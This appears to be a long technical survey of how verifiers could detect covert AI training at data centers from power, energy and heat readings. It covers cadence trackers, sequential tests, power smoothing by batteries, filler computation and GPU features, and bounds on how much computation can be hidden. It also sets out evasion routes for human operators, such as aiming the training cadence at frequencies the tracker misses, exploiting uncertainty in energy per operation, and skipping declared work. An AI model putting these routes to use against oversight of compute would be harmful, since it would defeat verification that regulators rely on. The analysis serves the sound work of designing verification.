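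The perfect score against mixing is weaker evidence than it seems, because when the dominant run's share of the power fell to as little as 20%, the rest went to other training and fine-tuning jobs, whose own lines could have set off the tracker. In a separate test, three classifiers caught every run that shared the meter equally with unrelated work. Neither test shows how well the method would find a training run that uses a tenth of the power at a busy inference site.

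### Adding up evidence over a day

Judging each of a day's 288 windows separately would produce about three false alarms at an honest site. Kimpson and colleagues instead combine the windows. A large training run lasts for weeks, and even a well-disguised one may repeatedly look slightly suspicious, so weak evidence can accumulate.

They first rank each window against 5,000 simulated windows without the large run. If m of those score at least as high, the window gets the value

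p = (1 + m) / 5,001

A small p means an honest site would rarely score so high. The test then converts p into a weight, e = 1 / (2√p), and multiplies the weights of successive windows. A window with p = 0.01 multiplies the running product by 5, one with p = 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and one with p = 1 halves it. The test raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000.

Five windows in a row at p = 0.01 would be enough to trigger an alarm, since each has a weight of 5 and the weights multiply to 5⁵ = 3,125. A window that outscores all 5,000 simulated ones has a weight of about 35, so two such windows would be enough. A clear training run could therefore trigger an alarm in ten minutes.

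The average weight at an honest site is 1, because the integral of 1 / (2√p) from 0 to 1 is 1. If the windows are independent, the product of their weights also has an expected value of 1, however many windows there are. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the product ever passes 1,000 is then at most one in 1,000. In the simulations, 3 of 2,000 honest sites set off an alarm within a day, which is consistent with that limit.

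The team simulated 200 day-long runs with each form of uneven work. The test caught every run with the first form within six hours. With the second, stronger form, it caught 44% within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. The test would have missed most of the remaining runs however long it continued, because their windows did not make the product grow on average. This was true even of some runs in which the tracker flagged windows more than twice as often as at an honest site.

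The 87% detection rate is an average over randomly chosen cadences. The strongest disguise worked best between about 0.9 and 1.3 Hz, where the tracker detected only 1% to 7% of windows. An operator who knows how the detector works could aim for that range. If all the runs that escaped were in that range, about a third of the runs there escaped, compared with 13% overall.

The test takes longer to detect a training run that starts well after monitoring begins. At an honest site most windows reduce the product, and by the formula for e it would typically be around 10⁻²⁴ after a day. If training began then, even an undisguised run would need about an hour and a half to raise the product above 1,000. The simulated runs avoided this delay because they began at the same time as the test. A verifier could restart the product every day, but the one-in-1,000 limit would then apply to each day instead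 of the whole monitoring period.

### What happens with real background noise

Parshall's study provides a partial check on the simulations. It mainly concerns small, undeclared training sites, but it also tests whether a training rhythm remains visible among ordinary electrical loads. Parshall added power logs from real training jobs to meter recordings from Caltech and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. For each hour of the recording, the detector measured the power in a chosen frequency range and compared it with the usual level at that meter.

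One of the jobs, taken from NLR's dataset, was a fine-tuning run on 16 H100s whose power swung by about 2.4 kW. Grid power arrives on three wires, called phases. When the job drew from only one phase, the detector found it in every hour at a building's main meter and at a larger meter supplying part of the campus. When the job drew evenly from all three, changes in the background load mostly hid it. This should matter less in a data center dominated by one run, because the run would be much larger relative to the background.

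The more serious problem was false alarms. Parshall set the threshold to allow about one a day. The typical rate was close to that, but in 3 of 18 tests with single-phase readings it was 7 to 13 times as high. The background had changed between the week used to set the threshold and the test weeks, and in one case a new spectral line had appeared. A standard statistical threshold, which assumes a steady background, did far worse. At Berkeley it should have raised false alarms in about 0.1 of 120 hours, but it raised them in 37 to 110.

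This is a problem for the day-long test, which relies on known false-alarm rates and independent windows. If new equipment adds a steady line, every window will look slightly suspicious for the same reason, and the product will grow until it passes 1,000. Parshall concludes that combining evidence over many hours helps only if false alarms are independent and their rate is known, and found that neither condition held in the data. Kimpson and colleagues say that a real verifier would need to calibrate the test on the site. That requires recordings known to contain no large training run, or artificial ones derived from the site's own traces.

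### Periodic loads that look like training

The tracker detects any regular cycle, whether or not training causes it. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that don't train a model but have a similar rhythm, and tested them on three classifiers that used more features than the tracker's score. The classifiers had separated training from ordinary inference perfectly, but they labeled at least 97% of the traces from each of the five loads as training.

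Three of these loads could plausibly occur at an honest site: a non-AI program that repeats a calculation, inference requests that arrive at regular intervals, and a power controller that oscillates. The other two did most or all of the work of training without producing a trained model. The team designed all five to resemble training, so the test shows that such mistakes are possible but not how often they would happen.

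The power controller is based on a measurement of a single A100, which produced a component between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz whenever its load varied, because of its own power management. Across many independent GPUs, this component should grow only as the square root of their number, so a synchronized training run would mask it. A site that only serves models, however, would have no training line to compare it with.

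Bulk inference with answers of equal length may be a more common source of confusion. At 20 milliseconds per token, answers of about 30 to 165 tokens would produce power cycles at frequencies within the tracker's band. However, a facility meter would record a strong line only if many servers ran these cycles in sync.

Gravitational-wave researchers catalog the unwanted lines their instruments produce and discard signals at those frequencies. A verifier could keep a similar list for each site, but would need access to the equipment to compile it. An operator who knew the list could also move the training cadence to a listed frequency. A job's frequency can also match a listed one by accident. In one of Parshall's tests, the detector ignored the frequencies where Berkeley's own equipment oscillated, which included the main frequency of the fine-tuning job. It found the job only through a neighboring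 frequency. A version that had also learned to ignore that frequency found the job in only 1% of hours.

### Small runs that the rules allow

An agreement might allow fine-tuning or training below a certain size, and those jobs also produce lines. In the simulation this caused little trouble because each small training run had only about 1% of the computing power and the threshold took the background into account. A permitted run that temporarily used most of the site would look much like a forbidden one.

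The height of the line gives only a rough idea of a run's size. A 10 MW swing could come from a 33 MW job whose power falls by 30% or a 12.5 MW job whose power falls by 80%. The verifier would also need to know how long the run continued and whether successive lines belonged to the same model. Kimpson and colleagues suggest using the site's total energy to judge size, but say that this only weakly limits how much computation could be hidden.

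A site full of agent experiments would be especially hard to analyze, because the strongest line might come from a different job every hour. The study did not simulate such a site.

### Training outside the searched band

The tracker's band covers iterations of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, but many real iterations are longer. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* uses periods of one to ten seconds, and the three jobs in Parshall's tests took 10 to 16 seconds per iteration (0.06 to 0.10 Hz). The site that Dominion recorded cycled most often at 0.2 Hz, so its main frequency would have been outside the band most of the time, though the tracker might have detected the multiples at 0.4 and 0.6 Hz.

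A verifier can extend the search to lower frequencies by using longer frames. A 16-second frame contains about five cycles at 0.3 Hz but fewer than two at 0.1 Hz. A 48-second frame would contain about five cycles at 0.1 Hz, but a five-minute trace would provide 11 frames instead of 36. The verifier would need longer recordings to follow a wandering line equally well, and the wider band would pick up more of the site's other equipment.

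Kimpson and colleagues argue that an operator who deliberately slows the cadence would make training less efficient, because fitting more work into each iteration means a larger batch and less progress per example. This argument doesn't apply to a large run that already has long iterations for ordinary reasons, or to asynchronous training, in which the chips don't all pause together and may have no common cadence.

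Higher frequencies may also contain useful signals. According to *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026), the power draw of some training loads fluctuates at 5 to 30 Hz during the high-power part of a slower cycle. A meter would need to take more than 60 readings a second to capture that whole range, and the facility's power supplies would weaken the fastest fluctuations before they reached the meter.

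## Batteries and power smoothing that flatten the load

Power smoothing is any hardware or software that evens out a data center's power draw. It can remove most of a training run's cadence before the facility meter can detect it. Operators install it mainly to protect the grid and their own equipment. Lower peaks can also save money by letting a site run more racks on the same power supply.

### How much storage one cycle needs

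The most direct method is to store energy while the chips draw little power and release it while they draw a lot. The 100 MW cluster from the earlier example draws 100 MW for 0.65 seconds of each iteration and 70 MW for the other 0.35 seconds, or 89.5 MW on average. To hold the grid's contribution at that average, a store has to absorb 19.5 MW for 0.35 seconds and then return 10.5 MW for 0.65 seconds. Either way, 6.8 MJ (1.9 kWh) flows through it. For a swing of ΔP that spends a fraction d of each period T at the upper level, the energy is

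E = ΔP × d × (1 − d) × T

The store therefore needs little energy capacity but must handle high power. An electric car's battery holds dozens of times as much energy but could not absorb anything close to 19.5 MW. A longer iteration of the same shape would require more energy capacity but no more power. For a ten-second iteration, the store would need 19 kWh.

Batteries are a poor match for these requirements. The battery in the *EasyRider* prototype can deliver at most 2.4 times its capacity per hour. If the same limit applied to charging, absorbing 19.5 MW would require about 8 MWh of such batteries, over 4,000 times the energy that moves in each cycle. Capacitors release energy much faster but store little for their size.

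### A rack power supply with its own battery

EasyRider, which a team at Stanford University proposed in April 2026, uses both. It sits between a rack and the row's direct-current supply. A passive filter made of coils and capacitors absorbs fast fluctuations (above about 4 Hz in the prototype), a battery handles slower ones, and a converter keeps the rack's voltage constant.

The battery's control circuit lets the power drawn from the grid move toward the rack's power at a speed proportional to the gap between them. In terms of power, the paper's control equation becomes

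dP_grid/dt = β × (P_rack − P_grid)

The prototype uses β = 0.1 per second. Suppose a rack's power suddenly drops from 100% to 20% of its maximum. Grid power starts falling at 8% per second, a tenth of the 80% gap, and falls more slowly as the gap closes. It reaches 49% after ten seconds and 24% after thirty. The gap can never exceed the rack's maximum power, so grid power never changes by more than 10% of that maximum per second. This part of the system uses no software or predictions, so it also works when a job crashes. A separate, slow software controller keeps the battery about half charged.

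The same equation gives the share of a wave with frequency f that still reaches the grid:

1 / √(1 + (2πf / β)²)

| Time between repetitions | Share of the swing that remains |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 1.6% |
| 2.5 seconds (Dominion's 0.40 Hz cycle) | 4% |
| 5 seconds (Dominion's most common cycle) | 8% |
| 10 seconds | 16% |
| 22 seconds | 33% |

In the 100 MW example, the 1 Hz wave would shrink from 17 MW to about 0.27 MW. Slower patterns would shrink much less. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) describes checkpoints at which power drops steeply and recovers tens of seconds later. The drop from a 30-second pause would still reach 95% of its full depth on the grid side. A facility meter could therefore record when a job starts, stops and saves checkpoints, even if the iteration cadence had almost disappeared.

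The training cadence may also be easier to detect than one would expect from the percentages. If every rack has an EasyRider unit, the units weaken all the racks' fluctuations at a given frequency by the same proportion, so the training line keeps its height relative to the noise from other racks. The units don't smooth fluctuations from cooling equipment or meter errors, which are therefore more likely to hide a 0.27 MW line, only 0.3% of the site's power. No published study appears to have tested a detector on power smoothed this way.

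### Results from the prototype

The Stanford team built a 10 kW unit, with less than a tenth of the capacity a modern AI rack needs. They tested it with a scaled-down version of Microsoft's production trace, in which the deepest dips come about every 22 seconds, and with traces from two old GPUs training a small language model. The unit limited power changes to 10% of its maximum per second. It also kept fluctuations faster than 2 Hz under the team's chosen limit of one ten-thousandth on a normalized scale.

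The parts cost about $3,500, or $0.35 per watt. At that price, equipping a 100 MW cluster would cost $35 million. The team puts the cost at less than 1.25% of the price of a GB200 rack.

Smoothing the power drop when a job stops takes far more storage than smoothing its iterations. By the team's sizing formula, a 100 MW cluster that suddenly dropped to 20 MW would need at least 222 kWh of usable storage to keep to the same ramp limit, more than 100 times what the one-second cycle needs. The battery would also have to absorb 80 MW at first, and this power requirement determines its size. As a result, the prototype used less than 1% of its battery's capacity.

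Such shallow cycles cause little wear. The team's aging model predicts that the battery would last about 60 years with a measured H100 trace, and about ten years with deeper and more frequent swings. In practice, some smoothing batteries have needed replacing within weeks or months, according to 董's *AI数据中心用电新难题*, a Chinese article based on Bloomberg reporting. Part of the difference may come from using the wrong batteries. Those in a typical UPS can supply power for only minutes and aren't meant for repeated smoothing, according to *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026).

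### Filler computation

Operators can also smooth power without storing energy, by giving the GPUs useless work during the pauses. SemiAnalysis' *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt Scale* describes this as an early, desperate measure by engineers surprised by the problem. The technique has since become more refined.

Choukse and colleagues built a program called Firefly that checks each GPU's activity every millisecond and runs matrix multiplications when activity drops. It slowed training by less than 5%, but the constant monitoring took up many CPU cores. Because of how the multiplications and the training job shared the GPU, a fault in one could also crash the other.

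Oracle's cloud division detects pauses differently. Its software, described in *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes*, repeatedly sends the GPU a tiny task and times it. If the task finishes quickly, the GPU is idle and the software starts the filler. It stops the filler when the task takes longer, because that means the training job needs the GPU. The software reacts within about 5 milliseconds, fast enough to fill the dips in almost any training cycle. Oracle reports little loss of performance but gives no figure.

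Meta runs its filler all the time, because starting and stopping it for each pause would have required major changes to the company's AI software. The filler reduces its work on any part of the chip where it detects competition from the training job. Ardestani and colleagues report that the filler can draw nearly 800 W per GPU and slows training by less than 3%. On a region-scale training cluster, it eliminated the power pulses that training caused.

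The main cost of filler computation is electricity. Filling every dip in the 100 MW example would use another 10.5 MW on average, or 12% more energy. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that comes to about $9 million a year, so EasyRider units at the prototype's price would pay for themselves in about four years, ignoring their own energy losses. The Stanford team measured a larger saving, with EasyRider using 19% less energy than filler computation. But much of that saving came from avoiding a warm-up period, which would matter far less in a run lasting weeks than in the team's short test.

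### Smoothing features in the GPU and its power supply

NVIDIA's GB200 has a built-in version of filler computation. The operator sets a minimum power level, and the chip burns extra power whenever the workload would draw less. The operator can also limit how quickly power rises and falls. When Choukse and colleagues simulated this feature on their production trace, with the minimum at 90% of the chip's power limit, energy use rose by 10.5%.

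The feature can't flatten the load completely because the minimum can't go above 90% of the limit and brief peaks can reach at least 110%, leaving a range of at least 20% of the limit. In the 100 MW example, raising the low phase from 70 MW to 90 MW would cut the swing to 10 MW, and the 1 Hz wave would still measure 5.7 MW. The hardware also wears out with use. Choukse and colleagues consider its expected life reasonable compared with a GPU's typical five years, while Oracle estimates one to two years, depending on use, and doesn't consider the feature a practical long-term solution.

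For the newer GB300, NVIDIA added capacitors to the rack's power supplies, where they take up about half the space. They store 65 joules per GPU, according to NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI*. Smoothing the one-second cycle in the 100 MW example takes 68 joules per GPU, so the capacitors could almost flatten it. If power fell by 80% instead of 30%, smoothing the same cycle would take 182 joules per GPU. The 65 joules can offset a one-kilowatt drop in a GPU's draw for only about 65 milliseconds.

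In NVIDIA's test, the new power supply lowered the peak demand of a language-model training job by 30% and removed most of the rapid fluctuations. Its capacitors can't smooth the start and end of a job, so the system limits the GPUs' power at the start and burns power at the end.

### Site batteries and scheduling

A large battery at the grid connection can smooth slower changes in the whole site's load. However, according to the EasyRider paper, the swings still pass through the site's own wiring, the operator has to buy enough capacity for the expected peak in advance, and a single failure exposes the grid to the whole load. *Grid-Mode-Aware AI Data Center Power Smoothing* (2026) proposes adding a supercapacitor and splitting the smoothing between it and the battery by timescale. Its controller also aims to suppress swings at the grid's natural frequencies, since reducing the overall variation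 may not prevent resonance.

Scheduling can help when several training jobs share a site. In *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?*, Le Roux Tardif (2026) proposes giving jobs different iteration rates and start times so that their power swings partly cancel, though this slows the jobs somewhat. The paper also describes how separate jobs might synchronize if a shared power limit slows the chips when total demand is high. A fast response moves the jobs out of sync, but a response delayed by more than half an iteration can bring them into sync. Several small, permitted jobs could then produce one strong line and look like a single large run. This comes from theory and simulation, and nobody has measured it at a real site.

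Inference schedulers can smooth power too. *Smoothing the Ramp, Not the Peak* (2026) found that splitting long prompts into smaller pieces reduced the average ramp in GPU power by 7% to 35%, depending on the number of simultaneous requests, but did not change peak power. A verifier may therefore also need to update its model of honest inference when an operator changes schedulers.

| Method | What it removes | Main cost | Use in 2026 |
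|---|---|---|---|
| Filler computation | Almost any training dip | Extra electricity; training up to 5% slower | Meta and Oracle |
| GPU power minimum | Part of each dip | About 10% more energy; limited life | Built into the GB200 |
| Rack capacitors | Short dips, and shallow ones of up to about a third of a second | Half the space in the power supply | Supplied with the GB300; also planned for the GB200 |
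| EasyRider | Most of any cycle shorter than about ten seconds | $0.35 per watt | A 10 kW prototype |
| Site battery | Slower changes across the site | Large capacity bought in advance; wear | Some sites, including xAI's Colossus |

No public source appears to count how many sites use each method. Large operators often combine them. Oracle lists capacitors, energy storage, GPU features and software, and Google describes its own technique for managing the power and temperature swings of training. The operator of xAI's Colossus site in Memphis added batteries after gas turbines developed cracks. But 董 reports that many new data centers have too little smoothing equipment because developers are in a hurry to build.

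### Whether grid rules require smoothing

According to Choukse and colleagues, utilities may limit how fast a load rises or falls, how far it can move within a short time, and how much of its variation lies in a critical frequency range, such as 0.1 to 20 Hz. PJM's planned ramp-rate requirements would add to these limits. No grid rule appears to require a particular smoothing device.

Southern Company's cap already requires some smoothing for the largest jobs. If the cap applies to the amplitude of each spectral line, the 100 MW example would have to reduce its 1 Hz wave from 17 MW to 10 MW, a cut of about 40%. Even removing half the swing barely affected Kimpson and colleagues' line tracker, so an operator who did only what the cap requires would probably remain detectable. The operator's own interest in steadier power is a stronger reason than the cap to remove the rest of the swing.

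### What a flat trace is worth

A flat trace at the grid connection is good evidence against training only if training sites rarely produce one. Suppose a verifier considers training and inference equally likely, and inference always produces a flat trace. If one training site in ten has strong smoothing, a flat trace lowers the probability of training from 50% to 9%. If nine in ten have strong smoothing, the probability falls only to 47%. The evidence weakens as smoothing spreads, even if no operator is trying to hide anything.

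Honest operators have good reasons to install smoothing equipment and may receive it as a standard part of the power supply, so its presence isn't evidence of bad faith. Inference doesn't cause the same kind of power swings as training, so an operator that declares only inference has less reason to buy a large smoothing battery. But Meta's cluster can run either training or inference, and an operator might reasonably prepare a site for both.

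### Measuring behind the store

A store hides the cadence from the grid but not from every meter on the site. Apart from losses, the power that reaches the chips is the grid's power plus whatever the store supplies:

P_chips = P_grid + P_store

If P_grid is constant, all the variation in P_chips must appear in P_store. In the 100 MW example, a meter on the store would show power alternating between 19.5 MW going in and 10.5 MW coming out, including the 17 MW wave at 1 Hz that is missing from the grid connection. A meter between the store and the chips would also record that wave.

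Measuring the actual load behind a site battery is fairly easy. The verifier needs one meter on the battery, or one on each line from the battery to the buildings. Separate meters also help when several data centers share a grid connection. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* points out that measurements in that case generally can't identify which data center contributes most to an oscillation.

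Measuring the unsmoothed load is much harder when the energy storage is inside the rack. The Meta site has 60 main switchboards, but if every rack smoothed its own load, they would carry only smoothed power. The verifier would have to measure inside about 2,300 racks of 36 GPUs each. The workload's cadence is still present inside the rack. In NVIDIA's test, the power entering the new power supply was smooth, but the power leaving it for the chips had the same spikes as before.

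The verifier might not need to meter every rack. If a training run uses half of a site's racks, the chance that a random sample of 20 racks includes none of them is about one in a million. If the run uses a tenth of the racks, the chance is 12%. Racks whose power dips at the same moments probably belong to the same job, so a sample could also indicate the job's size. But the verifier would have to change the selection unpredictably so that the operator couldn't keep the run off the metered racks.

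Moving the meter doesn't help against filler computation, because the filler keeps the chip's own power draw steady. A current probe might still distinguish filler from training by faster fluctuations in the current, but the published probe studies did not test this. Filler could also confuse a telemetry classifier, since some of Rahman and Tajdari's disguises worked by changing the chip's level of activity. If a verifier uses Kimpson's signature check, the reference recordings would need to include any smoothing software that runs alongside the declared work. Otherwise, switching on that software could set off alarms at an honest site.

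## How much hidden computation an energy reading leaves room for

Batteries and capacitors can remove the rhythm from a power trace, but they return nearly all the energy they absorb, so total energy use hardly changes. Some AI rules concern total computation. For example, US Executive Order 14110, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Every operation uses energy, so an electricity reading might reveal how many operations a site performed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests this calculation and notes that if a verifier meters the AI chips alone, the "only" other thing it needs to know is their energy efficiency.

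*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, October 2026, revised November) examines how well power readings limit the computation an operator can hide. It covers how much computation a chip carried out, not whether that computation was training or inference.

### Why one reading fits many workloads

Kimpson and colleagues describe a chip's power as

P = r × F + P₀

where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy per operation, and P₀ is overhead, the power the chip draws without computing anything. A meter gives only P. A chip that performs 100 trillion operations a second at 2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each uses 200 W for them. So does a chip that performs 200 trillion at 1 picojoule each.

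The energy per operation depends on four things, and the operator controls all of them:

| Factor | Why it matters | Effect on an A100 |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | Numbers with more bits need more circuitry | 13.5-fold |
| Values of the numbers | Circuits use energy when a bit flips between 0 and 1 | 1.88-fold |
| Data movement | Fetching numbers from distant memory costs more | 1.04-fold |
| Voltage | Energy grows with the square of the voltage | About 1.5-fold (an estimate) |

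Across 60 combinations of the first three factors, the energy per operation ranged 25-fold, from 0.786 picojoules for 8-bit integers to 19.5 picojoules for 32-bit decimal numbers.

Matrix values alone can substantially change how much power a GPU draws. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, had an A100 multiply matrices of one fixed size. It drew about 239 W when all the entries in each matrix were the same and 398 W when they were random, although the random case ran 4% slower.

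Ordinary software changes also affect energy per operation. According to *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026), a GB200 can do about 40% more work per joule by emulating 32-bit multiplication with 16-bit arithmetic, which users can turn on just by changing a setting.

*Joule is FLOP* (Liu, Mo et al., 2026) predicted the energy use of known programs on the newer B200 from a fixed energy per operation. The predictions were off by 5.9% on average and 25% at worst. A model that also counted data movement inside the chip reduced the average error to 0.7%, but it relies on the chip's own counters and needs recalibration for each card and each kind of data, so a verifier with only an outside meter couldn't use it. In one test, the paper's matrix multiplication ran 5% faster than the best version in NVIDIA's library while the chip stayed at its 1,000 W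 limit. The amount of computation can therefore change by 5% without changing the power reading, even when nobody is trying to hide anything.

### How the bound works

Kimpson and colleagues define β as the largest amount of hidden computation consistent with an energy reading, divided by the most computation the chip could have done in the declared number format over the same period. If β is 0.5, the operator could have left computation equal to half of that maximum out of its declaration.

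Suppose the declared work takes up a share h of the chip's capacity. Each declared operation might cost anything from r_low to r_high, so the verifier has to accept an energy total based on r_high. If the work actually cost less, the difference could have paid for hidden operations. Uncertainty about the overhead leaves some more energy unexplained. Together, these allow hidden work of up to

s × h + b

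The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free, which limits it to

γ × (1 − h)

The symbols have these meanings:

- s = (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden, where r_hidden is the lowest possible energy cost of a hidden operation. It measures how uncertain the declared work's energy use is.
- b = ΔP₀ / (r_hidden × F_max), where ΔP₀ is the uncertainty in the overhead and F_max is the chip's top speed in the declared format. It converts spare overhead energy into hidden operations.
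- γ is the chip's top speed in the hidden work's format divided by its top speed in the declared format.

More declared work provides more cover but leaves less time. The worst case for the verifier is the value of h at which the two limits are equal, which gives

β* = γ(s + b) / (s + γ)

For the A100, Kimpson and colleagues assume that the verifier has confirmed the declared work's format, a 16-bit one called fp16. This narrows its energy cost to between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation. The hidden work uses 8-bit integers and costs as little as 0.51 picojoules per operation. That is below the 0.786 measured earlier because the chip is already switched on, so the hidden operations add only their own energy. The overhead is uncertain by 41.2 W, and the chip's top fp16 speed is 312 trillion operations a second. These figures give:

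- s = (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 = 2.14
- b = 41.2 W / (0.51 picojoules × 312 trillion per second) = 0.26
- γ = 624 / 312 = 2, because the A100 handles 8-bit integers twice as fast as fp16
- β* = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26) / (2.14 + 2) = 1.16

The worst case occurs when declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity. The remaining 58% of the time, at twice the speed, is enough for 1.16 times as many operations as the chip could do in fp16 over the whole period. The value can exceed one because β counts hidden operations against fp16 capacity. With the speeds Kimpson and colleagues measured, γ is 1.25 and the bound falls to 0.91.

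A verifier that did not check the number format would have to allow for the whole 25-fold range. Then s would be about 37, and almost any amount of declared work would provide enough energy to fill the chip's free time with hidden operations.

### How much an operator could really hide

The bound may be too pessimistic. It combines the lowest energy figures for declared work, overhead and hidden work, and a real chip may not be able to reach all three at once. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also built a schedule and ran it on another A100. It hid 0.41 of the chip's capacity without using enough extra energy, compared with an honest run, to raise an alarm. The true worst case for this chip is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

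The 0.41 figure counts operations rather than useful work. The hidden operations use about 0.54 picojoules each, whereas operations in a real language-model layer used at least 2.5 in another of the team's experiments. At 2.5 picojoules per operation, the energy hidden by the schedule would be enough for only about 0.09 of the chip's capacity, which is still a lot for a verifier to miss.

### What narrows the bound

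Kimpson and colleagues then calculated how far the bound falls as the verifier learns or assumes more. Each row below keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| Added knowledge or assumption | What it changes | β* |
|---|---|---|
| The declared format is confirmed | Starting point | 1.16 |
| The verifier re-runs the declared work and knows the chip's clock speed and data movement | Uncertainty in the declared work's cost falls from 1.09 to 0.05 picojoules | 0.34 |
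| Hidden work costs as much as a real language-model layer | Cheapest hidden operation rises from 0.51 to 2.53 picojoules | 0.071 |
| The chip was in use throughout | Overhead uncertainty falls from 41.2 to 31.3 W | 0.059 |

Re-running the declared work accounts for 0.82 of the total fall of 1.10 in the bound. The verifier runs the same code on the same data and measures the energy, so the operator can no longer overstate how much energy the work needs. But the verifier's chips may differ from the operator's. Results from A100s of the same model agreed to within 2% to 3%, and the allowance of 0.05 picojoules for chip differences is an assumption based on that. With an allowance of 0.2, which might be more realistic for chips from different manufacturers, the bound would be 0.54.

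Re-running the work also helps very little unless the verifier knows the clock speed of the operator's chip. Voltage usually rises with clock speed, so the same work can use different amounts of energy, and the bound stays near one if the speed is unknown. The chip could report its clock speed, the site could fix it, or an antenna might pick it up from outside, but Kimpson and colleagues consider none of these methods ready for use.

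Adding only the assumption about hidden work to the starting point has a similar effect, giving a bound of about 0.40. The lowest energy figure in the first two rows comes from multiplying zeros, which does no useful work. Kimpson and colleagues therefore measured a layer of Pythia-6.9B, a small language model, processing real text with mostly 8-bit arithmetic. Each operation used 2.54 picojoules in one configuration and 3.21 in the other. Other useful work might use less energy per operation, so the figure of 0.059 applies only to hidden work that uses at least as much as this layer.

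Once all these conditions are met, overhead accounts for about 70% of what remains. A trusted direct measurement of overhead would reduce the bound to about 0.03.

### Conditions that may not hold

All these figures assume that the declared work ran. If the operator skipped it, the time and energy set aside for it would be free for something else. By the same formulas, the worst-case limit would rise from 1.16 to 2, the most the chip can do with 8-bit integers. A power meter can't rule out that the work was skipped, so the verifier would need separate proof, such as a cryptographic record of the computation.

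The declared work in the experiments also resembled training or prefill more than decode. Large matrix multiplications reuse each number many times, so data movement changed their energy use by only 4%. Kimpson and colleagues expect a much larger effect for work limited by memory speed. An operator that declares mainly decode might therefore have more room to hide computation than these results suggest.

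Newer chips could raise the bound as well. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) measured 1,926 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit format and 7,700 trillion in the 4-bit format FP4, so γ could reach 4. If s and b stayed the same, the bound would rise to 1.56. FP4 operations probably also use less energy, which would raise the bound further. On a smaller Blackwell chip, *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025) recorded a power draw of 17 W for a test program in FP4 and 46 W in the 8-bit format FP8.

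Kimpson and colleagues argue that anyone secretly training a frontier model would probably use a 16-bit format. Assuming this lowers the A100's starting bound from 1.16 to 0.66. The argument is weaker for newer chips. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes training software that keeps its main weights in 32 bits but can also use 8-bit copies.

The measurements come from individual A100s, and nobody has extended the formula to a whole facility, where an operator can choose how to divide declared work among thousands of chips. If the per-chip bounds added up, an operator would need about 17 chips to hide one chip's worth of work at a bound of 0.059, and between two and three chips at a bound of 0.41.

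Kimpson and colleagues used the chip's own energy counter, but a real verifier would use an outside meter. That meter would also record cooling and power-supply losses, which add to the uncertain overhead. Metering each chip separately would avoid much of this, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that it might require changes to server design. Inspectors might also have to check for hidden cables and unmetered generators.

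Filler computation would be another source of uncertainty. It raised energy use by 12% in the earlier 100 MW example, and a verifier who knew only the total energy use couldn't tell whether that extra energy went into filler or hidden training.

### Amount and type are different questions

Even an exact count of operations would not be enough to tell training from inference. The training cluster in the 100 MW example uses 2,148 MWh a day, the same as an inference site that draws a steady 89.5 MW. Only the training cluster has a spectral line at 1 Hz, which a cadence detector could find. Variation in energy per operation also weakens the argument that training must be detectable from its energy per token, since the energy used per fp16 operation alone varied twofold on the A100.

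The shape of a trace is less useful for measuring the amount of computation. If energy per operation and overhead can change freely from moment to moment, a detailed trace reveals no more about the number of operations than the total energy does. Real chips limit these changes, because their power can change only so fast and their control systems follow certain rules. Kimpson and colleagues expect that a verifier who modeled these limits could learn more from a detailed trace, but they didn't calculate how much.

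Enforcing a limit on the size of training runs would require both the shape of the power trace and the total energy used. The shape can show that a run is probably under way, and the total puts an upper bound on its size. A disguise that hides one may not hide the other. A battery hides only the shape, while an operator who keeps the total within the range of honest work might still produce a visible training cadence. Kimpson and colleagues did not test whether an operator could avoid both kinds of detection at once.

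## What heat adds to a power reading

A limit based on total energy works only if the meter records all the electricity that reaches the chips. Heat gives a verifier a second measurement of the same energy, but temperature follows power too slowly to help much in recognizing what kind of work the chips are doing.

### How slowly temperature follows power

Suppose a chip and its heat sink warm and cool as a single block. When the chip's power changes, the block's temperature moves toward a new level and covers 63% of the gap in a period called the time constant, τ. If power instead rises and falls f times a second, the temperature swings by only a fraction of what a lasting change of the same size would cause:

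1 / √(1 + (2πfτ)²)

EasyRider's battery follows the same equation with τ = 10 seconds. In a chip with that time constant, a one-second training cycle would have about 1/63 of its full effect on temperature. With a time constant of five minutes, which might suit a large volume of cooling water, it would have about 1/1,900 of its full effect.

| Pattern in the power draw | Share left with τ = 10 seconds | Share left with τ = 5 minutes |
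|---|---|---|
| Training iterations of 1 second | 1.6% | 0.05% |
| Training iterations of 10 seconds | 16% | 0.5% |
| Reinforcement learning cycle of 90 seconds | 82% | 5% |
| Jobs that alternate every few minutes (10-minute cycle) | 99% | 30% |
| Jobs that alternate every half hour (1-hour cycle) | Nearly 100% | 89% |

In the 100 MW example, the 1 Hz wave has an amplitude of 170 W per chip. If every extra watt eventually warmed a chip by 0.05°C, a lasting increase of 170 W would warm it by 8.5°C. The 1 Hz wave would change its temperature by only 0.14°C with the shorter time constant and by less than 0.005°C with the longer one. As with EasyRider, other 1 Hz fluctuations in power would shrink by the same factor, so the training line would still be detectable with a perfect thermometer. Real thermometers introduce errors, and changes in airflow and pump speed add more.

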